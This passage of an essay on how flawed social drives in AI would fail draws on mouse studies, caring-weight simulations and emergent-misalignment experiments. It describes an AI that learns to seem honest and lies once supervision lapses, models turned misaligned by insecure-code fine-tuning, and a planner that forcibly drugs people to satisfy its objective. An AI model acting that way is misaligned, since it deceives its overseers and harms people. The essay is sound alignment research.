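An agent with a negative caring weight will accept a loss to hurt people. At a weight of −0.5, another person's loss of 10 is worth 5 to the agent, so it will accept a loss of 4 to cause it. A sign in a program is either right or wrong, so this mistake has no mild version, and a stronger drive makes it worse.

In 2019, OpenAI researchers training a language model from human ratings reported that a code change had accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Overnight, the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to score lowest. The researchers saw the problem as soon as they looked at the results, so a reversed sign may be easier to catch than a moral circle with a gap in it, though a more capable AI might have reason to hide what it enjoyed.

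An AI can also learn to want something that merely accompanies what its programmers wanted. Suppose they reward it whenever a supervisor, whom Byrnes calls Hugh, approves of what it does. Hugh approves of some acts that are honest and others that only seem honest to him, so the AI is likely to learn to make a good impression on him. Byrnes expects "coming across as honest" to be easier to learn than honesty, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AI comes across. Programmers could try to stop the learning after the AI had acquired good motives and before it discovered deception, but Byrnes doubts that the good motives would come first.

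Suppose this AI would gain by lying on 100 occasions and Hugh would catch 95 of the lies. It tells the truth on those 95 occasions and lies on the other five. If Hugh goes on holiday and nobody replaces him, it lies on all 100. Its behaviour can change suddenly while the defect in its drive stays the same, and a test under close supervision would reveal almost nothing about that defect.

Byrnes would rather make the AI dislike confusion and delight in understanding. He hopes it would then admire people who explain things truthfully and be proud to do the same itself. He admits that the plan sounds convoluted and that he is unsure how this works even in people.

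### Killing the neurons behind parental care

These predictions are about machines that don't exist, but biologists have damaged social drives in mice and observed the results. How laboratory mice treat strange pups depends on their sex and experience. Most virgin males attack them, while virgin females usually gather them into a nest and care for them.

In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) studied cells in the hypothalamus that produce galanin, a signalling molecule. Byrnes counts the hypothalamus as part of the Steering Subsystem, so damaging these cells is closer to altering a reward function than most brain injuries are. The researchers injected a virus that made only the galanin cells produce a toxin, which killed about 60 per cent of them on average.

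The effect depended on how many galanin cells died. Among 23 virgin females, those with more surviving cells generally spent more time caring for pups (correlation 0.46). Females that had lost few cells remained maternal, whereas those that had lost more than half tended to stop caring, and more of them attacked. Mated males showed a similar loss of care. Three weeks after mating, when most males look after pups, only 2 of the 14 that had lost more than half their galanin cells did so, compared with 9 of 12 control males. The controls had received the same injection but lacked the added gene that the virus needs to make its toxin.

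The data can't establish the apparent threshold at 50 per cent, because the researchers compared animals above and below that line, and a steady decline would also have produced a difference between the groups. The correlation of 0.46 means the number of surviving cells accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in care. Only about a quarter of a female's galanin cells became active when she looked after pups, so a count of all of them is a rough measure of the damage to her parental drive.

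The change from care to attack is clearer. Among animals with heavy neuron loss, many virgin females attacked pups, but no mated males or nursing mothers did. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015), Catherine Dulac, who led the research, describes the damaged mated animals as largely indifferent. She inferred that one group of neurons drives care, another drives infanticide, and each inhibits the other.

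Later experiments support her. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (Miyamichi, 2024) describes how cells that promote care in females and cells that promote infanticide directly inhibit each other. In mothers, the first group becomes easier to excite and the second becomes harder to excite.

A simple model shows how such a circuit could turn a gradual loss into a sudden reversal. Let the caring cells receive an input *c* and the attack cells an input of 1, and let each group subtract twice the activity of the other:

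care = max(0, *c* − 2 × attack)

attack = max(0, 1 − 2 × care).

In a healthy animal with *c* = 3, care is 3 and the attack cells are silent. Care falls with *c*, and at *c* = 0.6 care is 0.6 and the attack cells are still silent. At *c* = 0.4, the caring cells can no longer silence the attack cells. The attack cells suppress the caring cells, which then inhibit the attack cells even less, until care is 0 and attack is 1. Raising *c* back to 0.6 doesn't restore care, because *c* would have to exceed 2. If mating has already cut the attack cells' input to zero, care still falls with *c* but no attack occurs.

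The real circuit has many more parts, but the model matches the main result that the same damage leads to attack in virgin females and indifference in mated animals. It also gives programmers a reason to follow Byrnes's advice to leave out the hostile drives. An AI without them would have no attack circuit for a weak social drive to release, so it should become indifferent gradually. Indifference can still be fatal, as it would be for a pup nobody retrieves or keeps warm.

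Neglect may also have its own mechanism. In *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, researchers stimulated a different group of hypothalamic cells in virgin females whose caring cells were intact. These females retrieved 18 per cent of the pups, while the comparison group retrieved 70 per cent, and a few became aggressive. A mouse can therefore stop caring because something else has suppressed its parental drive, and an engineered drive might be vulnerable to similar interference.

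In another experiment, Wu and colleagues studied virgin males with a genetic defect in the vomeronasal organ, a scent sensor in the nose. These males attacked pups far less than other males did, and many cared for them. This resembles an error in scope, because a fault in one detector changed how the males treated a whole class of beings while the circuits for care and attack both remained in place. The fault benefited the pups, but a fault in an AI's detector for people could just as easily turn care into neglect.

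### When a backup hides the damage

Losing oxytocin, a hormone often associated with maternal love, has little effect on maternal care in mice. Hagihara, Miyamichi and Inada (2023), in *The importance of oxytocin neurons in the supraoptic nucleus for breastfeeding*, deleted the oxytocin gene from most of the neurons that use it in adult females, then let them have pups. Every mother they tested still retrieved pups, though more slowly, and the total time spent on care was about normal. Killing the neurons made no further difference. Virgin females without the gene were more likely to ignore pups, so oxytocin seems to matter more for starting to care than for continuing.

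Miyamichi attributes the mothers' resilience partly to other hormones. Estrogen also promotes maternal care and plays the larger role in females, whereas males rely more on oxytocin and care for pups much less without it. Even in mothers, losing oxytocin matters when food is scarce and stress is high, a weakness that a test under comfortable conditions would not have revealed.

Breastfeeding in the same mothers had no such backup. Of the 13 mothers without normal oxytocin, 7 lost their whole litter within a day of birth, most likely because the pups got no milk, compared with none of the 9 mothers in the comparison group. In each litter, either nearly all the pups survived or none did. Most of the mothers that lost litters had fewer than 200 working oxytocin cells in the supraoptic nucleus, a small brain region. Pups that survived the first day grew normally. The same damage therefore barely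 affected care but caused something close to a threshold failure in feeding.

Redundancy can create a threshold. Suppose a mother has two hormonal routes to caring and either is enough. Her caring would not visibly change if she lost one, but it would disappear if she then lost the other. The backup protects against a single fault but also hides it. Programmers who saw an AI behave well after a small defect would need to know whether the damaged part was unimportant or the AI was now relying on its last backup.

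Some parts of the parental system have no backup. In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) deleted the receptor for either estrogen or progesterone from galanin neurons. Either deletion prevented the usual rise in care during pregnancy, and giving birth didn't make up for it. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward may be more like these two receptors than like interchangeable hormones. On Byrnes's account, they do different jobs and one restrains the other, so neither could replace the other.

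Damage can also remove one part of care and leave the rest. In *Involvement of MCH-oxytocin neural relay within the hypothalamus in murine nursing behavior*, researchers killed about 72 per cent of another cell type, the MCH neurons, in virgin females. The females spent less time crouching over pups, as mice do to nurse them and keep them warm, but licked them as much as before. Orikasa (2021), in *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour*, describes mice bred to lack these neurons. Females crouched less but retrieved pups normally, and virgin males became aggressive towards pups. An observer who measured only licking or retrieval would have missed the females' deficit.

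### Frontal damage before and after learning

Human brain injuries give some idea of how much the timing of a defect matters. Adults who suffer damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes often become irresponsible and feel less guilt. They can usually still explain how people should behave, and most don't become violent criminals.

Damage in infancy can be worse than damage in adulthood. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two young adults with frontal injuries from before the age of 16 months. Both had normal general intelligence and had grown up in stable homes, yet they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. This is probably because adults keep what they learned before the injury, whereas these two were never able to learn it.

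An AI whose reward function was faulty from the start of training would have no earlier period of normal caring to draw on. If that fault kept it from learning what people's feelings mean, a small mistake could damage its caring more than the same mistake made after training, even without the errors that continued learning adds.

But two patients can't establish a general rule, and their injuries were not small. The frontal cortex is also part of Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, so these patients had impaired learning and, as far as anyone knows, normal innate drives. A brain-like AGI with a defective social drive would instead learn well from the wrong rewards.

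### From damaged brains to faulty code

The animal studies show that weakened caring can end in indifference or attack, and that a backup can hide damage. They can't show how often software would fail in these ways. A virus that kills 60 per cent of a group of cells leaves thousands of others doing similar work, which may be why some care survives. A program might use the same number for the strength of sympathy throughout, so an error in that number would affect every decision. It would have backups only if programmers built them in.

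The damage is also less selective than an error in a reward function. *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* (Tsuneoka and Funato, 2021) lists experiments in which galanin neurons in and around the same region affected sleep, body temperature and mating. A mouse that has lost these neurons may therefore neglect pups partly because of those other effects. A mouse's care for pups is also narrower than human compassion. Ammari and colleagues point out that most wild virgin females kill pups, so the spontaneous care shown by virgin females in the laboratory may be peculiar to laboratory strains.

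There is little evidence from software so far beyond accidents like OpenAI's and simulations in which researchers switch off an agent's concern. The predictions below therefore rest mostly on reasoning about how each defect would work.

| Defect | Expected shape of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drive too weak | Graded across varied choices; abrupt if a backup runs out or a hostile drive takes over | Care fell as galanin cells died, and some virgin females attacked (Wu and colleagues); mothers without oxytocin still cared for pups (Hagihara and colleagues) |
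| Wrong set of beings | Total disregard for each being left out; overall harm grows with the number left out | Byrnes's account of the moral circle; male mice with a faulty scent sensor stopped attacking pups (Wu and colleagues) |
| Sympathy Reward without Approval Reward | Abrupt: pleasure by force once the AI is able to impose it | Byrnes's argument; no direct test |
| Approval Reward without Sympathy Reward | Patchy: decent where a norm applies, indifferent or manipulative elsewhere | Byrnes's argument; no direct test |
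| Wrong sign | Abrupt, and worse than disregard | OpenAI's reversed reward in 2019; attacks by virgin female mice are only a loose parallel, since a separate circuit drives them |
| Wrong target, such as looking honest | Hidden under supervision, then abrupt when supervision fails | Byrnes's argument about which motive is easier to learn |

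## Experiments that vary how much artificial agents care

Researchers have built agents, much simpler than a brain-like AGI, in which concern for another is a number in the program. They can lower that number slightly and watch how the agent behaves. Nobody can do this with a person's sympathy, or yet with the social drives of a brain-like AGI. In these simulations, a slight loss of caring may change nothing or almost everything, depending on how close the agent already was to a tipping point, which varies with the situation.

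### Agents that share food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, based their first simulation on an experiment with capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. The simulated agents have an energy level and a drive, a number that grows as the energy level moves away from its target. An agent receives reward when its drive falls, so it learns to keep itself fed. To make an agent care about its partner, the researchers added the partner's drive to the agent's own:

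drive = own drive + *w* × partner's drive.

Feeding a hungry partner then brings reward, much as it would with Sympathy Reward. The caring weight is *w*. Man had worked on a related idea with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself.

The researchers used three environments. In the first, one agent has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to a partner, which can do nothing for itself. In the second, the food and the partner are at opposite ends of a row of five positions, so the agent has to fetch the food and carry it across. In the third, two agents roam a flat field, and occasionally one has an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it.

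In all three environments, only agents whose own drive included the partner's (coupled agents) learned to help. Agents that could observe the partner's energy, but whose own drive ignored it, did no better than agents that couldn't observe it. Coupled agents that couldn't observe the partner's energy fed the partner far more often than it needed, while those that could tended to feed it when it was hungry.

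Yoshida and Man compared a weight (*w*) of 0.5 with one of zero, so their results don't show what happens in between. A rough calculation for the first environment gives some idea. An agent's drive is about 2.94 higher at low energy than at high energy. If the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy, passing food lowers the partner's drive by 2.94 and has a one-in-ten chance of raising the agent's own by the same amount. An agent that looks one step ahead should therefore pass when *w* is above 0.1. If both have low energy, passing means staying hungry, and the agent should do it only when *w* is above 1.

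So agents with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 should behave the same way, feeding themselves first and their partners second. An agent that looks further ahead should share at a much lower weight, since a fed partner stays fed for about ten steps. But these agents learn from experience, and at a very low weight the reward for sharing might be too small for an agent to detect among the other changes in its reward. The weight at which trained agents start sharing could then be higher than the calculated one.

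Yoshida and Man also tried something close to a defect of content. They hid the partner's energy and showed the agent only an outward "expression", five numbers that depended on that energy. The agent learned to interpret its own expressions, then applied the same decoder to its partner's. In the row of five positions, when the agent had the coupling and could see its partner's expression, pairs survived for about 2,600 steps on average with a trained decoder and about 1,100 with an untrained one, whose readings were essentially arbitrary. Without the coupling, they survived for about 350. Badly misreading the partner therefore removed much of the benefit of caring, but not all of it. The averages are uncertain by several hundred steps, and an untrained decoder gave no comparable benefit in the first environment.

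### The same coupling in two tasks

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built an even simpler agent in order to find the exact point at which its behaviour changes. This agent doesn't learn. It predicts how each sequence of actions would affect its own internal state and chooses the best. Its distress is the amount by which its energy falls short of a set point, and its partner's distress adds to its own:

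coupled distress = own distress + λ × partner's distress,

where λ is the strength of the coupling. Suppose the set point is 0.7, the agent's energy is 0.55 and its partner's is 0.20. The agent's own distress is 0.15 and its partner's is 0.50, so with λ at 0.5 the coupled distress is 0.40. The agent never scores its partner's welfare as a separate goal. It helps, when it does, because its partner's hunger makes its own predicted state worse.

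In the first task, the agent has one item of food and chooses once whether to eat it, pass it to its partner or do nothing. When the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20, the agent switches from eating to passing when λ reaches about 0.91. Passing scores 0.400 less than eating when λ is zero, and 0.077 more when λ is 0.95. Passing leaves the agent with less energy, 0.54 compared with 0.79 if it eats.

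Lowering the coupling from 0.95 to 0.90 is therefore enough to stop the agent sharing, and lowering it further to zero would make no difference. This is a threshold failure, as expected when the agent has only one decision to make.

In the second task, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with food at the left end and its partner at the right. To help, it must fetch the food, carry it past a hazard and hand it over. Sanyal tried λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and also varied the metabolic load, which determines how quickly the agents burn energy and how much they gain from food. The agent helped at every value of λ from 0.25 up under low load, but at no value under medium or high load.

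An agent whose coupling fell from 1 to 0.5 would stop sharing in the first task but keep rescuing its partner in the corridor, at least under low load. Under heavier load, an agent with full coupling behaves exactly like one with none, so a programmer who tested it only then couldn't tell whether its social drive worked.

Sanyal also damaged the coupling in agents that normally helped. Cutting it reduced the rate of helping from 100 per cent to zero in both tasks, as did giving the agent a false reading of its partner's energy. A sham operation that left the coupling intact changed nothing. The false reading did more harm than the untrained decoder did in Yoshida and Man's row of positions. This may be because Yoshida and Man's agents learned with the bad decoder from the start and could find habits that happened to work, whereas Sanyal's agent couldn't adapt.

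These are small simulations with a passive partner, a handful of actions and no chance events. Sanyal repeated each main condition with 64 random seeds, but the program is deterministic and the results were identical, so each condition's 64 runs amount to a single observation. The simulations show that a graded coupling can produce all-or-nothing helping, but not how common that would be in an agent with a wide range of choices.

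### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) added chance and a partner that makes its own decisions. Its agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A selfish player therefore earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other player does.

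Each agent scores an action by

(1 − *L*) × own points + *L* × other player's points.

The weight *L* runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that counts only the other player, and an agent at 0.5 counts both equally. We can calculate how much concern an agent needs in order to cooperate in a single round. Against a player who cooperates, cooperating scores 3(1 − *L*) + 3*L*, which is 3, and defecting scores 5(1 − *L*). Cooperating is better when

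3 > 5 − 5*L*, or *L* > 0.4.

Against a player who defects, cooperating scores 5*L* and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better when *L* is above 0.2.

To compare these values with the caring weights used so far, which leave the agent's own gains at full value, we divide *L* by 1 − *L*. The two thresholds become 0.67 and 0.25, which are the ratios of gain to harm in the two temptations. When the agent defects against a cooperator, it gains 2 points and the other player loses 3. When it defects against a defector, it gains 1 and the other player loses 4. An agent with *L* between 0.2 and 0.4 would therefore behave oddly, cooperating with players who defect and defecting against players who cooperate.

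The agents in the simulation don't always take the better-scoring action. The probability that one cooperates is

1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where *d* is how much better cooperating scores than defecting, and β sets how consistently the agent picks the better option. Against a certain cooperator, *d* is 5*L* − 2. With β at 4, a value that Albarracin and colleagues used, the agent cooperates 12 per cent of the time when *L* is 0.30, 27 per cent at 0.35, 50 per cent at 0.40, 73 per cent at 0.45 and 88 per cent at 0.50. Random choice has turned the step into a slope, rather as a variety of choices does. With β at 40, the agent would almost never cooperate at 0.35 and almost always at 0.45, so an agent that chose more consistently would bring the step back.

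In the simulations, the researchers gave both players the same *L* and counted the rounds in which both cooperated. Some agents also learned about their partner from its past moves.

| *L* | Equivalent caring weight | Mutual cooperation, with learning about the partner | Mutual cooperation, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
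| 0.70 | 2.33 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Albarracin and colleagues describe this as a "sharp but continuous" crossover, which is a steep but graded failure by the definitions used here. If both agents start by counting each other as much as themselves and then lose a third of their caring weight, mutual cooperation falls from 83 per cent to 53 per cent, or to 28.5 per cent if they don't learn about each other. If they start with a weight of 2.33, losing more than half of it does less damage, and cooperation falls only to 83 per cent.

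However, an agent with a high weight (*L* = 0.6) kept cooperating with a completely selfish partner, which earned nearly 5 points a round while the caring agent got almost nothing. It cooperated even with a partner that it correctly predicted would always defect. Programmers who set the weight high to stay clear of the boundary would therefore make the agent exploitable, unless they gave it some way to withhold help.

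### Why the boundary moves

Albarracin and colleagues call the boundary path-dependent, meaning that it lies in a different place when only one player's weight changes than when both change together. They don't mean that an agent that stopped cooperating would need extra concern to start again, as in the mouse circuit model described earlier. With the partner's *L* fixed at 0.7, mutual cooperation was already 49 per cent when the agent's own *L* was 0.20, and 73 per cent at 0.25.

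But a second set of runs with the partner at 0.7 gave only 1.8 per cent at 0.2, 11.7 per cent at 0.3 and 46.9 per cent at 0.4. The agent's expectations may explain the difference. If the agent is sure its partner will defect, the one-round formula gives 50 per cent at 0.20 and 73 per cent at 0.25, almost exactly the first set of results. If the agent is sure its partner will cooperate, the formula gives 1.8, 11.9 and 50 per cent at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, close to the second set. If so, the boundary moved from 0.2 to 0.4 because the agent's beliefs differed, while its concern for the partner stayed the same. An AI's mistaken beliefs about people could then matter as much as a defect in its social drives.

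The boundary also depends on the payoffs. In a simplified version of the game, agents with *L* at 0.3 cooperated with each other in 78 per cent of rounds under the usual payoffs, and in 17 per cent and 99 per cent under two other sets of payoffs. Someone who tested only one set could conclude that a weight of 0.3 was nearly useless or nearly perfect.

Near the boundary, in the runs where half the rounds ended in mutual cooperation, agents kept switching between cooperative and uncooperative spells. Their cooperation rate varied over time about four times as much as at weights well above the boundary. Programmers could treat such inconsistency as a warning that an agent is close to the boundary. But the warning depends on some randomness in the agent's choices, so Sanyal's deterministic agent would not produce it.

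Planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation near the boundary. When one player planned three rounds ahead instead of one, mutual cooperation fell from 53 to 46 per cent at *L* = 0.4 but hardly changed at 0.5. Planning increased cooperation when the partner copied the agent's last move. At *L* = 0.3, an agent that looked two rounds ahead cooperated 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for one that looked one round ahead, because it could predict that cooperating would benefit it. Good planning can therefore make up for weak caring, as long as the other player can reciprocate.

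The game is a poor test for a reversed sign, where agents value each other's losses. Two such agents defected in every round, and two selfish agents defected in 99.9 per cent of rounds. An agent that would give up some of its own reward to hurt its partner looks the same here as one that doesn't care, because hurting the partner requires no sacrifice.

### How much caring a situation demands

The tipping point depends as much on the situation as on the agent, so it would help to measure it separately for each situation. In 2024, Willis and colleagues proposed such a measure, the self-interest level, for social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if everyone does. Willis and colleagues imagine that the players agree to exchange part of their rewards. The self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each player can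 keep while the exchange still resolves the dilemma. For the prisoner's dilemma above, the same calculation as before gives 60 per cent, because giving away 40 per cent of one's reward and receiving 40 per cent of the other player's has the same effect as setting *L* to 0.4.

The lower a situation's self-interest level, the more concern for others it requires. In simple games, the level follows from the payoffs. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the idea to games that unfold over many steps, where nobody can calculate the level on paper. The method estimates it by training agents with reinforcement learning, starting with selfish ones. Its three test environments have larger numbers of players.

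A table of such levels would show programmers how far a caring weight might slip in each situation before behaviour changed. The table would have gaps, since a very capable AI would meet situations nobody had thought to simulate. The measure also assumes that everyone shares, but an AI that cared about people would often deal with people who didn't care about it. The game between the caring agent and the selfish one gives some idea of what could happen then.

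### Language models trained on bad examples

Nobody can set the caring weight of a language model directly, but researchers have trained models on different amounts of bad material and measured how badly they behave afterwards. Jan Betley and colleagues began this work in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further, on the narrow task of writing code with hidden security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a result researchers call emergent misalignment.

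Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, the model became mildly misaligned when a quarter of the examples were bad. With insecure code, it took three-quarters. The researchers also tracked a "toxic persona" pattern of internal activity, which is strongest when the model processes the words of morally dubious characters. This pattern grew noticeably stronger when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

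In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They found that how misalignment increased with the share of insecure code depended on the questions they asked. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of its training examples. Training on insecure code alone does produce misaligned answers to such questions, so there appears to be a threshold between 90 and 100 per cent.

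The threshold disappeared when the models were told to write their answers as Python code, which resembles the insecure examples in their training data. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when 20 per cent of that data was insecure code, and 25.0 per cent of the time when 90 per cent was. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 31.2 to 43.3 per cent over the same range. The average rate never fell as the share of insecure code grew, but most of the increase came at the low end, which is evidence against the idea that small errors do only small damage. Even 5 per cent insecure code produced some misaligned answers under this instruction.

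The average across questions also hides jumps on single questions, as an average across an agent's many choices can. On some questions, misalignment appeared abruptly once the share of insecure code passed a certain point. On others, it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra copies of the model with different random seeds and found that chance couldn't account for the peaks.

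Researchers can also vary the dose by changing a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes adding a set of patterns linked to misalignment to a model that had received no bad training. As the researchers increased the strength, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. The increase was gradual, but an experiment limited to the two weakest doses would have found almost no effect.

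### Sudden changes during training

Misalignment can also appear after a model has learned most of its training task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code at regular points during fine-tuning. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, the two versions behaved almost identically until step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task. Its behaviour then deteriorated sharply. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by the last safe checkpoint, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early.

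The definition of a safe checkpoint may make the onset look more abrupt than it was. The researchers counted a checkpoint as safe if the difference between the two models was not statistically significant, so a slow decline would pass as safe until it was large enough to detect. The timing also varied, with two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in their random seed reaching their last safe checkpoints at steps 24 and 12. Only 2 of the 12 open models developed the problem in both of their runs.

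In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition inside a model as it became misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model from the same family on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The risky advice made the model misaligned. They found that the direction in which training changed the model turned suddenly at about step 200, but not in the later phases. These internal signs didn't consistently match the model's behaviour.

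Recovery also seemed sudden at first, probably in part because the model was responding to the length of the answers. About 40 examples of safe advice appeared to correct it, which fits a report by Wang and colleagues that 120 examples of secure code did the same for GPT-4o. But Rao and colleagues noticed that their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery vanished after they matched the lengths. The speed of the original change was therefore weak evidence about the model's values.

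The scoring can also make a gradual change look abrupt. In several of these studies, a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the researchers count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose a model's average score declines steadily from 90 to 20, and every answer is within 5 points of the average. The share of misaligned answers will stay at zero until the average reaches 35, then climb to 100 per cent by the time it reaches 25.

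Choices unrelated to the dose also affect the results. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that when researchers enlarged the add-on, misalignment in coherent prose answers fell from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, describes models that learned only unusual preferences, about aesthetics or excrement. They gave misaligned answers 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.0 per cent in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. At rates this low, researchers can't assume that the bad content of the examples caused the misalignment.

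### From language models to brain-like agents

These experiments are weak evidence about brain-like AGI, even where their results are solid. Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to what a language model learns before fine-tuning. Training on an enormous amount of human writing teaches it to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so fine-tuning on such code makes the model act more like a villain in other ways too. On this account, a small amount of fine-tuning has a large effect because the model has already learned a complete bad character. A brain-like AGI, which would not get its motives by imitating text, might contain no such character.

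A bad training example is also a different kind of defect from a weak social drive, because it demonstrates the wrong behaviour rather than giving too little reward for the right one. In the tests, a language model answers questions with nothing at stake for it, so the tests don't measure its caring weight.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing a faulty reward function when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving inaccurate answers. The reward was a single number and contained no examples of villainous speech, yet the model became increasingly misaligned as training went on. So a mistaken reward on a narrow task can change behaviour outside that task. But o3-mini had also learned from human writing first, and the researchers suspect that the reward drew on something already in the model. Testing this would require repeating the experiment on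 a capable agent that had never learned to imitate people.

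## What optimization pressure does to a small deficit

Optimization pressure is how thoroughly an agent searches for the options that score highest on its objective. The simulated agents described above had only a handful of actions to search. A very capable AI could compare a vast number of plans, including many that no person would think of. A flaw in its objective that makes no difference among ordinary plans might then determine which plan scores highest. The AI could therefore treat people worse because it searches more thoroughly, even if it cares about them as much as before.

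### Byrnes's argument that planning leads to ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He first notes that an AI couldn't run companies for years or found new sciences by acting at random, so something has to explain how it finds the rare actions that work.

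Byrnes then claims that only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, which he thinks gives language models nearly all their abilities. The other is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI searches for actions that will bring about its preferred outcomes. Reinforcement learning and planning both do this, and a brain-like AGI would use both.

Byrnes next claims that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented science and industry without anyone giving them training data, and he doubts that the models could do the same. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only a test of results would stop their errors from piling up. Over the centuries, that test would matter more, and what the models had learned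 from people would matter less. This part of the argument matters a good deal for language models but hardly at all for a brain-like AGI, which would plan and learn from rewards from the start.

Finally, searching for the best plan turns a mild objective into ruthless behavior. If programmers write "it's good if the human is happy", the AI looks for whatever makes the human's happiness most probable, which might be forcibly drugging them. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes cites the experience of researchers who built such systems before language models came to dominate the field, and a 2020 DeepMind article on specification gaming, in which agents satisfy an objective as written but not as intended.

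Readers disputed several of these steps in the comments. One suggested other routes to high ability, such as training a model on its own best answers after long thought, or building language models into conventional programs. Byrnes replied that a model trained on its own answers would also learn its own mistakes, and that today's models perform badly in fields missing entirely from their training. Another reader thought it more than 50 per cent likely that developers could keep a language model's character good by continuing to train for it as the model learned new things. Neither exchange ended in agreement.

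The reader who suggested other routes to high ability also doubted that training would favour a ruthless AI, because someone who only pretended to care about their friends would have to keep up a false story and would probably lose those friends. Byrnes answered that a ruthless agent can copy any behaviour that works for a sincere one, so training that rewards results should at best be neutral between them. The reader pointed out that evolution could also have favoured either kind, and it mostly produced people who aren't sociopaths. According to Byrnes, that's because evolution couldn't build a single-minded drive for grandchildren into the brain, and because people don't plan well enough over the long term to profit from one. He may be right, but his answer implies that sincerity can win when agents have a limited ability to plan.

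The most obvious objection is that people plan well enough to build civilizations and mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees and attributes this to human social drives. He thinks an equivalent for AI probably exists, although nobody has worked it out. His conclusion is therefore about an AI without working social drives, and he doesn't say what planning would do to one whose drives were 5 per cent too weak.

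One reader's comment describes how a planner's search could exploit a small defect. A planner compares only its own evaluations of the futures it predicts. If those evaluations depend on concepts such as prudence or keeping promises, the planner would search for prudent plans. But a long enough search may also find plans that the AI rates as extremely prudent because of an error in its concept of prudence. The reader added that an AI that kept choosing plans because of such errors would also be bad at ordinary work, so engineers would have to fix some of the problem to make the AI useful.

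This gives more reason for hope about some errors than about others. An AI that misjudges the strength of a bridge learns from the collapse, but it may never see anything go wrong if it misjudges what people value. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, similarly says that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs, but not at goals that fit the training cases and go wrong elsewhere.

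### Dividing resources between a project and people

A weak concern for people is still part of the objective, so a planner will act on it whenever it is worth more than the alternatives. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources. It spends *x* on a project of its own and gives *h* to people, and *w* is its caring weight. In the simplest case, it values the outcome at

*x* + *w* × *h*.

Each unit the agent gives to people adds *w* to its objective and takes away the 1 that the project would have added. If *w* is below 1, every gift is a net loss, so the agent gives nothing, whether the weight is 0.99 or 0.01. If *w* is above 1, the agent gives people everything.

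Now suppose that each additional unit is worth less than the one before, and that the agent values the outcome at

ln *x* + *w* × ln *h*.

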